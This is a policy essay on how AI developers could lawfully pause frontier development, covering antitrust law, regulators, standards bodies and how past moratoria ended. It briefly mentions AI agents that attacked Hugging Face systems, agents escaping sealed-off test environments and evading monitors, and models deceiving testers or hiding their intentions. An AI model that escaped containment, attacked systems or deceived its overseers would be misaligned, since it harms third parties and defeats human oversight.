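European competition law also covers agreements that hold back technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

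Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car with a bigger tank can clean its exhaust more thoroughly because it can use more fluid between refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. The Commission found that this removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust better than the law required. The companies hadn't fixed prices or divided up customers, and this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development.

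The Commission did not object when the carmakers also cooperated on a standard shape for the tank's filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and software to control the dose. This cooperation left each company free to build a cleaner car than its rivals. AI developers could likewise agree on a common format for reporting incidents or a minimum set of safety tests, as long as each remained free to do more.

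A pause would limit technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, and the European treaty lists that among the things competitors may not agree to do. The pause has the opposite purpose, since the carmakers' agreement kept a product more harmful than it needed to be. The treaty allows an exception for an agreement that brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition.

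Washing-machine makers used that exception in 2000, after nearly all of those selling in Europe had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The Commission approved the agreement because buyers would recover the higher price through smaller electricity bills and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The case shows that rivals in Europe can sometimes lawfully agree to stop making a product. But these companies could calculate the savings, and they still competed to sell better machines. Developers defending an AI pause would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and they would be holding back their best products.

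### What companies can do under existing law

Joint safety standards are the least risky form of cooperation, because they set a minimum and let each company choose its own pace. Holland & Knight expect a court to see an agreement to slow down collectively very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A standard can still slow development if meeting it takes time. But if rivals chose a standard that they knew nobody could meet for six months, a court might treat it as an agreement to pause.

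Companies can also use standards to shut out competitors. In 1980 US makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the manufacturers in 1988. An AI standard will be easier to defend if outside experts have real influence over it and small developers can meet it at reasonable cost.

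Agency guidance would help companies predict how federal officials will treat them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share responsibility for competition law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead reported in June 2026 that the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and that several respondents had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants the agencies to specify in any new guidelines when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

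A group of companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. At the start of the coronavirus pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days. In July 2020 the department told six drug companies that it didn't intend to challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments. That plan is a poor precedent for a pause because it was meant to increase supply. Neither guidelines nor a letter would bind a court, a state attorney general or a subscriber who sues.

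The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more definite protection, even against private plaintiffs. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff generally recovers only the actual loss. In the earlier example, that would reduce the award from $360 million to $120 million. AI developers could rely on the Act's protection to build better monitors together or to study why models deceive their testers.

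They couldn't rely on the Act to protect a pause. It generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts members' other research, except where the restriction is needed to stop them misusing one another's secrets, so it wouldn't cover a promise to halt separate training runs. Holland & Knight also describe the protection as only partial and recommend involving the government.

### The argument over an exemption

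In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories, "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials can promise not to sue over such talks, but they can't cancel a customer's right to sue unless a statute authorizes it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows something similar. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against government and private antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to restrict supply would stretch the law, and would need a president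 who thinks the danger is real. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware.

Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but needn't wait for them, or for an exemption, "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He is right about embedded evaluators, whom both companies have since let in without an exemption. His argument doesn't extend to a joint limit on training, because the evaluators' reports would help to prove that the companies had agreed to it.

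*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead. The leading companies do stand to gain a lot from a badly written exemption. They could agree to spend less, preserve their positions and define safety by standards that only they could afford to meet. Critics abroad have similar suspicions. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

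These suspicions don't show that the companies are insincere, and a narrow exemption could reduce the opportunity for abuse. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Section 708 is a partial model. Officials chair and keep a transcript of the meetings where companies draw up an agreement, which expires after five years unless renewed. An exemption for AI could also ban discussion of prices, wages or customers and give new developers the right to join on equal terms. Congress has reason to be careful, because other industries have sought similar protection, including tobacco companies in the 1990s.

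### A legal duty to stop

A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when its model crossed a capability threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with anyone. The law could also include the inspections and penalties that are risky in a private agreement.

The law would have to require the stop, because a law that only allowed companies to agree on one might leave them open to private suits. It would also protect only the conduct it covered. If Congress ordered a 30-day stop and the companies privately agreed to extend it to 90, the law wouldn't protect them for the other 60 days. A state could impose the duty instead. But if the state left companies to work out the terms among themselves, federal courts would protect them only if the state had a clear policy of replacing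 competition and its officials actively supervised the result. A US law also wouldn't excuse an agreement that broke European rules.

In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to impose such a duty. Several AI statutes have been proposed since. Developers are free to lobby together for a law that imposes the duty, and the subscribers suing them say they don't object to that.

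## Using regulators and standards bodies to make stopping ordinary

Lorry drivers in the European Union must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, and nobody thinks less of a driver who pulls over for one. The law does four things for the driver:

- It binds rivals. Drivers for competing hauliers have to stop too, so a haulier loses no business by allowing the break.
- It supplies a trigger that people trust. A recorder in the cab measures driving time, and neither the driver nor the employer chose the limit.
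- It gives the driver an accepted reason. An impatient customer can complain about the law but can't blame the driver.
- It changes what courts, insurers and investors treat as normal care. If a driver crashes after seven hours without a break, the haulier can't answer that everyone drives that long.

Rivals can arrange some of this among themselves, at some legal risk, but only a public authority can bind a company that refuses to join.

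### How a standard works without a ban

A technical standard is a published description of good practice, usually written by a committee of experts and companies. Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, so it doesn't reliably bind rivals. It can still give a company an accepted reason to stop and change what counts as normal care.

Suppose a standard tells AI developers to halt a test when an agent leaves its sealed-off environment. A developer that halts can tell investors it is following the standard, which sounds routine. If another developer continues the test and its agents damage somebody's systems, it will have to explain in court why it ignored the advice of its own field. Its insurer may charge more or refuse to renew the policy. US courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence.

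Without a standard, a company can defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do, but this sometimes fails. In March 1928 two tugs on the US east coast lost two coal barges in a gale. They had no working radios, but other tugs that did heard the storm warning and took shelter. Few owners supplied radios, so the tugs' owner could say it had followed the custom of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

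An AI developer therefore can't be sure a court will excuse it for continuing because everyone else did. But the tug owner learned what the law required only years after the storm. With a written standard, the owner could have known beforehand.

### The cigarette advertising ban

In the late 1960s every large US cigarette company advertised heavily on television and radio, partly to stop rivals from taking its customers. From 1967 a federal rule required stations that carried these advertisements to broadcast roughly one anti-smoking message for every three of them, and people began to smoke less.

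In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told the Senate on behalf of the industry that cigarette companies would end broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress didn't grant the immunity and banned the advertisements itself from 2 January 1971.

This worked as a joint stop. All the companies left the air on the same day without having to trust one another, and no investor could mistake a company's absence for a shortage of money. The companies also did not need an agreement that a customer could challenge in court.

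The companies also saved money at first. By the Federal Trade Commission's count, their spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971. By 1975 it had risen to about $491 million, roughly its old level after inflation, because they had switched to competing through magazines, billboards and promotions. Kaplan expects a limit only on pretraining to shift AI developers' efforts in the same way.

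Two studies suggest that the companies benefited from the ban. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin's *Finessing the Political System* (1988) drew this conclusion from share prices. Woodrow Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) found that competition weakened and profit margins rose afterwards. A likely reason is that newcomers find it harder to launch a brand without television.

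The ban's benefit to health is less clear. Average consumption fell from about 4,300 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970, but rose again to about 4,150 by 1973. Once the advertisements were gone, stations no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages. Other things also affected smoking in those years, so the rise can't all be due to the ban. But a legislature that receives an offer like Cullman's should ask what the companies expect to gain, and what else would end along with the activity they propose to stop.

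### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and airlines kept flying the model. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Within three days, regulators had grounded the model almost everywhere.

| March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11th | China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m., and Indonesia grounded it too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. |
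| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the European Union's regulator suspended flights. The FAA said it had no basis for doing so. |
| 13th | Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States followed a few hours later. |

The Chinese regulator pointed out that both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off, and it cited a principle of zero tolerance for safety hazards. It did not claim to know why they had crashed. It and the other regulators wanted the MAX grounded until somebody showed that it was safe, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of danger before grounding it. On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify grounding the aircraft.

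Each order made the next one easier. After China acted, Singapore's officials didn't need to justify their caution, and by 13 March the FAA had to justify not acting. When it gave way, it cited new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data, which suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Outsiders can't tell how much this evidence influenced the decision and how much the FAA's isolation did.

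Boeing then had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could carry passengers again. The FAA gave its approval in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the agency had approved new pilot training. Because every airline that owned the MAX had stopped flying it at the same time, none of them looked timid, though airlines with other fleets could still take passengers from them. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, kept selling aircraft throughout.

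The new default applied to one type of aircraft and came only after 346 deaths. An AI rule adopted only after two disasters would be of little use if the first could be as large as some developers fear.

### Which AI rules can order a stop

By late 2026 several public measures covered frontier AI, but few of them gave anyone the power to halt it.

| Measure | What it requires | Can anyone order a stop? |
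|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Yes. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| US export controls | Companies must keep sensitive technology from specified foreign users | Partly. The government can cut off foreign users |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
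| Illinois's audit law | Developers must submit to outside audits | An audit alone halts nothing |
| White House Accord | Signatories promise four layers of controls and audits | No |

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the danger or take the model off the European market.

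These powers probably don't extend to training. The Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so the Commission would have had difficulty stopping that test even if it had known about it. The Commission could still make a dangerous model much less profitable, which matters to a company deciding whether to build one.

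The clearest US example of a government-ordered stop came from export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that models already on sale posed the same risk.

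So the US government can stop a commercial model very quickly. But Anthropic couldn't point to a threshold that applied to any company, and the order looked like an accusation. Hendrix sees the episode as a sign that the country needs more stable regulation. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

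### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes its four layers:

1. Controls inside each company monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
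2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The accord also has no trigger for a stop, and nobody can punish a signatory that ignores it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

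Londono (2026) views the joint commitment more favourably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord may matter more as a standard than as a rule. If a signatory's model caused serious damage and the company had no outside auditor, its lawyers would struggle to argue that such audits were unusual, because its chief executive or president had signed a promise to have them. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Doing so would bind companies that never signed, but Congress would still have to add a condition for stopping.

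Amodei signed the accord and has welcomed it. But he argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What standards bodies have written about stopping

Official guidance has said for some years that AI developers should sometimes stop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework advises that where an AI system presents an unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk well enough. It leaves each organisation to decide which risks are unacceptable.

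At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below it. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company sets its own level, so two companies with equally dangerous models can make different decisions without either breaking its promise.

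The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. They write the criteria for this themselves but must give them to the Commission, which can now ask why a company went ahead.

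The government testing institutes have mostly published methods and results. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, issued draft guidance under its earlier name on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The guidance advised developers to release a model only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute has helped develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. A safety case could serve as a restart condition, but only if somebody other than the developer judges it.

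The Frontier Model Forum has published advice on choosing capability thresholds and matching safeguards to them. Its members set their own thresholds and decide what to do when they reach one.

A company that wants to stop can therefore cite NIST, the Seoul commitments or the European code as its reason. It can't yet cite a common test result at which every developer has to stop, or common evidence that would let them all resume. NIST could define both without new legal powers. The standard would be voluntary, but if its trigger were measurable, a board that ignored it would have a specific decision to explain.

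### Anthropic's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". He proposed treating frontier models more like airliners, with compulsory tests and a government that could block or reverse a release, as Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports. On 30 November he went beyond releases and set out "an early outline" of a law that would also cover training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

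1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a frontier model when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
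3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit. This is the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
5. Pacing. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting safety and security standards to match.

The second and fifth principles both let a government order a stop, but they seem to place the burden of proof differently. Under the second, officials would have to find that a particular model was unacceptably dangerous, much as the FAA wanted evidence against the MAX. Under the fifth, a developer that reached the threshold would have to stop until it met the standard. That would suit a danger nobody has yet seen, but it would make the choice of threshold far more important. The drafters would have to decide which capabilities count, who measures them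 and how strong the matching safeguards must be.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." This leaves companies with a reason to stop over problems the law hasn't foreseen. If passing the official tests shielded a company from lawsuits, its lawyers could tell an engineer with a new worry that the company had already done everything required of it.

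Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers, because he thinks states must be free to respond as they see fit. The drawback is that a developer might face different triggers in different states and would in practice have to obey the strictest.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. The second, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier, is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

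The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first has no counterpart among his five, since it would hold back even a perfectly aligned system, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The first is also much harder to turn into a rule. An inspector can check whether a developer has installed a safeguard, but there is no agreed scale for comparing human and machine intelligence. Altman called the first principle "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

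In the statement, OpenAI acknowledges that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but OpenAI doesn't specify a regulator or a penalty. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would most clearly need the government's help with international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

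OpenAI may hope to use the White House Accord instead. Mint reports that Altman linked the perplexity limits to the signatories' promise to develop standards together. Meetings to develop those standards would let the companies discuss a common limit, but any limit agreed there would still be a private agreement between rivals and would carry the legal risk of one. A company could also withdraw when the limit began to hurt it.

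### Four ways for a government to slow its own developers

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published more concrete ideas. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four measures the US government could impose on American companies. They spent less than a week on the proposals and call them tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What inspectors would check |
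|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop making frontier models more capable, including internal ones | That all computing power is serving outside customers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use, for example, 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish | How the company divides its computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Automate research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier | Which model did the work, and when its training ended |
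| Maximum risk | Stay below a set level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month | The company's risks, as judged by outside assessors |

Under the second option, a company with 100,000 AI chips, for example, would use 70,000 to answer customers' requests, 25,000 for published safety research, and only the remaining 5,000 as it liked, including for training a better model. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety chips, so if it used them to improve its products, its rivals would get the improvements too. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares.

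The third option resembles Amodei's speed limit, but with a wait of nine months instead of two to three. Lifland and colleagues would choose the second or third option and use the pause as a stopgap while preparing them.

Lifland and colleagues regard the fourth option as the ideal because it targets the danger itself. A company that found a safer but less efficient way to build AI could be allowed to continue. But the option depends on judgements that nobody can yet make reliably. An assessor who couldn't tell 1 per cent from 3 would be of little use in enforcing the illustrative limit of 1 per cent a month, and even that limit would allow a chance of about 11 per cent over a year. They accept that subjective assessments are also easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

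Some people believe that the government could order companies to slow down today with hardly any preparation. This is technically plausible if the order restricts training runs, since an inspector can look for a training run more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Inspectors would still need to find all the chips, and officials would need the legal authority to issue the order and the will to use it.

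### Companies that write their own rules

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut everyone else out. The cigarette ban shows that this fear is reasonable, because the industry asked for the restriction, the legislature imposed it for its own reasons, and the established companies seem to have profited.

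The details of Amodei's plan fit the accusation only in part. A capability threshold stops the leaders first and gives those behind them time to catch up. A company looking for protection would also be unlikely to ask for more liability and stricter state laws. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators do fit the accusation, because they cost a small company a larger share of its income. A smaller developer would be exempt until it approached the frontier, but would then have to meet standards that its larger rivals had helped to write.

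A legislature can reduce this risk by having a public agency choose the tests, paying for small developers' audits and asking independent researchers to review each threshold. It should be most suspicious when companies propose measures on which they do well.

### Regulators that know less than developers

Le Pogam also objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

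The 737 MAX shows how an experienced regulator can fail, first by lacking information and then by letting flights continue after it had estimated the risk. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system that later pushed two of the planes into fatal dives. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

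AI officials would start with less experience and would regulate a product that changes every few months. They could also make the opposite mistake. If Anthropic was right about Fable 5, the Commerce Department caused the company to withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people over a minor flaw.

A regulator that knows little should prefer rules that need little judgement, such as a fixed wait after every new model or a fixed share of computing power. These rules are crude, but companies can predict them and officials can't easily bend them. Embedded evaluators could help officials learn enough to use finer rules later. The law should also give companies a quick appeal and require officials to publish their reasons for ordering a stop or declining to order one.

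### Governments that want to win

A government that sees AI as a race may not want anyone on its own side to stop. Three days before he signed the accord, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. InfoCom reports that he has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and some lawmakers have discussed a Senate committee on AI. But in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects a possible clash with the president. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

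His government doesn't oppose every stop. It acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it saw a threat from foreign users. That makes an order to withdraw a particular model on national security grounds much more likely than a general slowdown, which he would see as giving away the American lead.

China's position is also mixed. China Daily suspected that Amodei's plan was a club for the companies already ahead, which is understandable because he wants to cut off China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment while asking it to cooperate on safety. The Chinese government already requires a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of generative AI to the public, so it can keep a model off the market. It has used this power mainly to control models' output. Official guidance published in 2025 warned about people losing control of AI, but that year the government also set a target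 for AI agents and devices to be in use across more than 70 per cent of the economy's main sectors by 2027.

The two governments have begun to talk. After President Xi's visit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Amodei applauded the incident channel. The channel could eventually provide a trigger for stopping that both sides trust, because each would hear quickly about an accident in the other country, but neither government has promised to stop anything after such an accident.

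Regulators grounded the 737 MAX without a treaty, even though China and the United States were in a trade war. Each country could ban the aircraft from its own airspace, which immediately protected its own people. But a country that halts AI training at home gets no such protection from a model that its rival is still training.

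## Ending a stop without losing the norm

How a stop ends affects whether people will accept another one. If people think a stop may never end, they have reason to fight it from the start. If it ends without an explanation, they will suspect that it was for show and that the next one will be too.

Germany's nuclear plants are a standard example of a temporary stop that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. None of them restarted, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, uses the case to argue that an AI pause could also become permanent. He gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no predictable expiry date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He doubts that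 developers could prove a system safe even after decades, if they had to do so before continuing, because a model might hide its intentions under close examination.

Barnett's point about proof doesn't depend on the German case, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and had postponed the phase-out only months before Fukushima. A temporary stop is probably most likely to become permanent where a powerful group already wanted to end the activity.

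Suppose a developer halts training for a month after an accident, then resumes without reporting what it found or changed. The next engineer who wants a halt has to persuade colleagues who remember that the last one delayed training by a month and achieved nothing they could see. When OpenAI restarted in October 2026, outsiders could reasonably ask what had changed.

### A date, a condition or somebody's decision

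| What ends the stop | Why participants might accept it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | They know the cost in advance | The date arrives before anyone has solved the problem, or rivals spend the time preparing to sprint |
| A restart condition | The stop lasts only as long as the problem does | Nobody can meet the condition, or participants water it down |
| A third party's decision | Nobody has to trust a competitor's judgement | The third party delays, gives in to pressure or pursues its own aims |

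The choice between an end date and a restart condition also determines who has to justify their position. Once an end date arrives, anyone who wants a longer stop has to argue for it, while a restart condition requires those who want to resume to show that they are ready.

Participants can combine all three. Suppose several developers stop running powerful agents because their monitors missed an escape. They agree to resume when the monitors catch at least 95 of 100 staged escapes, and they name an outside evaluator to run the test. If the monitors pass on day 40, work resumes that day. If they are still failing on day 60, the stop lapses unless the evaluator publishes the results and extends it by 30 days, which it may do twice. The stop therefore cannot last more than 120 days without a new agreement. Work could resume on day 121 with monitors that still fail the test, so the developers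 have to decide at the start whether they could accept that.

### Flu researchers who stopped twice

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

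The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and international bodies discuss how to handle it. They didn't specify what outcome would let them resume. Governments were still working on their rules when the planned 60 days ran out, and the pause lasted just over a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over. They argued that it had achieved its aims in some countries, and told colleagues in the others, including the United States, to wait for their governments. A month later, the US health department published a framework for extra review of such experiments before it funded them.

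The pause seems to have held, and the researchers publicly gave their reasons for ending it. But the scientists who judged that it had achieved its aims were the same ones who wanted to resume, so anyone who distrusted them in 2012 had little reason to trust that judgement a year later.

The US government imposed the next stop in October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. The White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause had no set end date and would last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a policy, which took until 19 December 2017. It initially affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes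 of Health exempted around half of them.

The replacement was a committee in the health department that reviewed proposals to make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. It gave researchers a clear way to resume their work. But it reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics complained that it worked in secret and that its definitions let risky experiments through.

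A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ended it in countries such as China and Iran. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, and the pause continued.

A restart condition is easier to accept when the people who have stopped can meet it through their own work. The scientists at Asilomar replaced their halt with graded precautions in seven months, partly because they wrote the precautions themselves. Ending both government pauses depended on officials finishing a document, and laboratories could do nothing to speed that up.

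### Two moratoria on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspectors on one another's territory and no agreed end date. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

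On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September.

Soviet leaders blamed the French tests and the Berlin crisis for their decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961. But such a large series of tests must have taken months to prepare, and American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had used the moratorium to get ready. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the lesson was "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The way this moratorium ended had discredited uninspected moratoriums in general, although the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban tests everywhere except underground.

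The current moratoria have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

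The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, with roughly 300 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. A country that resumed testing on any useful scale could therefore expect other countries to know within hours. In 1960, detection of a small underground test was much less certain.

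The network is only part of the explanation. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992 and the Soviet Union more than 700, and the United States and Russia can now check their weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They gave up less by stopping than a country still learning to build a bomb would, which may be why India and Pakistan tested in 1998.

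These moratoria have come under strain. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the explosion. The organisation that runs the network replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Neither the United States nor Russia carried out a nuclear explosion in the months after Trump's announcement.

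Trump justified his order by what he thought rivals were doing. The network can refute a claim about a large explosion, but it may miss a very small or muffled one. For explosions that hard to detect, a government can believe or pretend that a rival is cheating, and nobody can settle whether it is true.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

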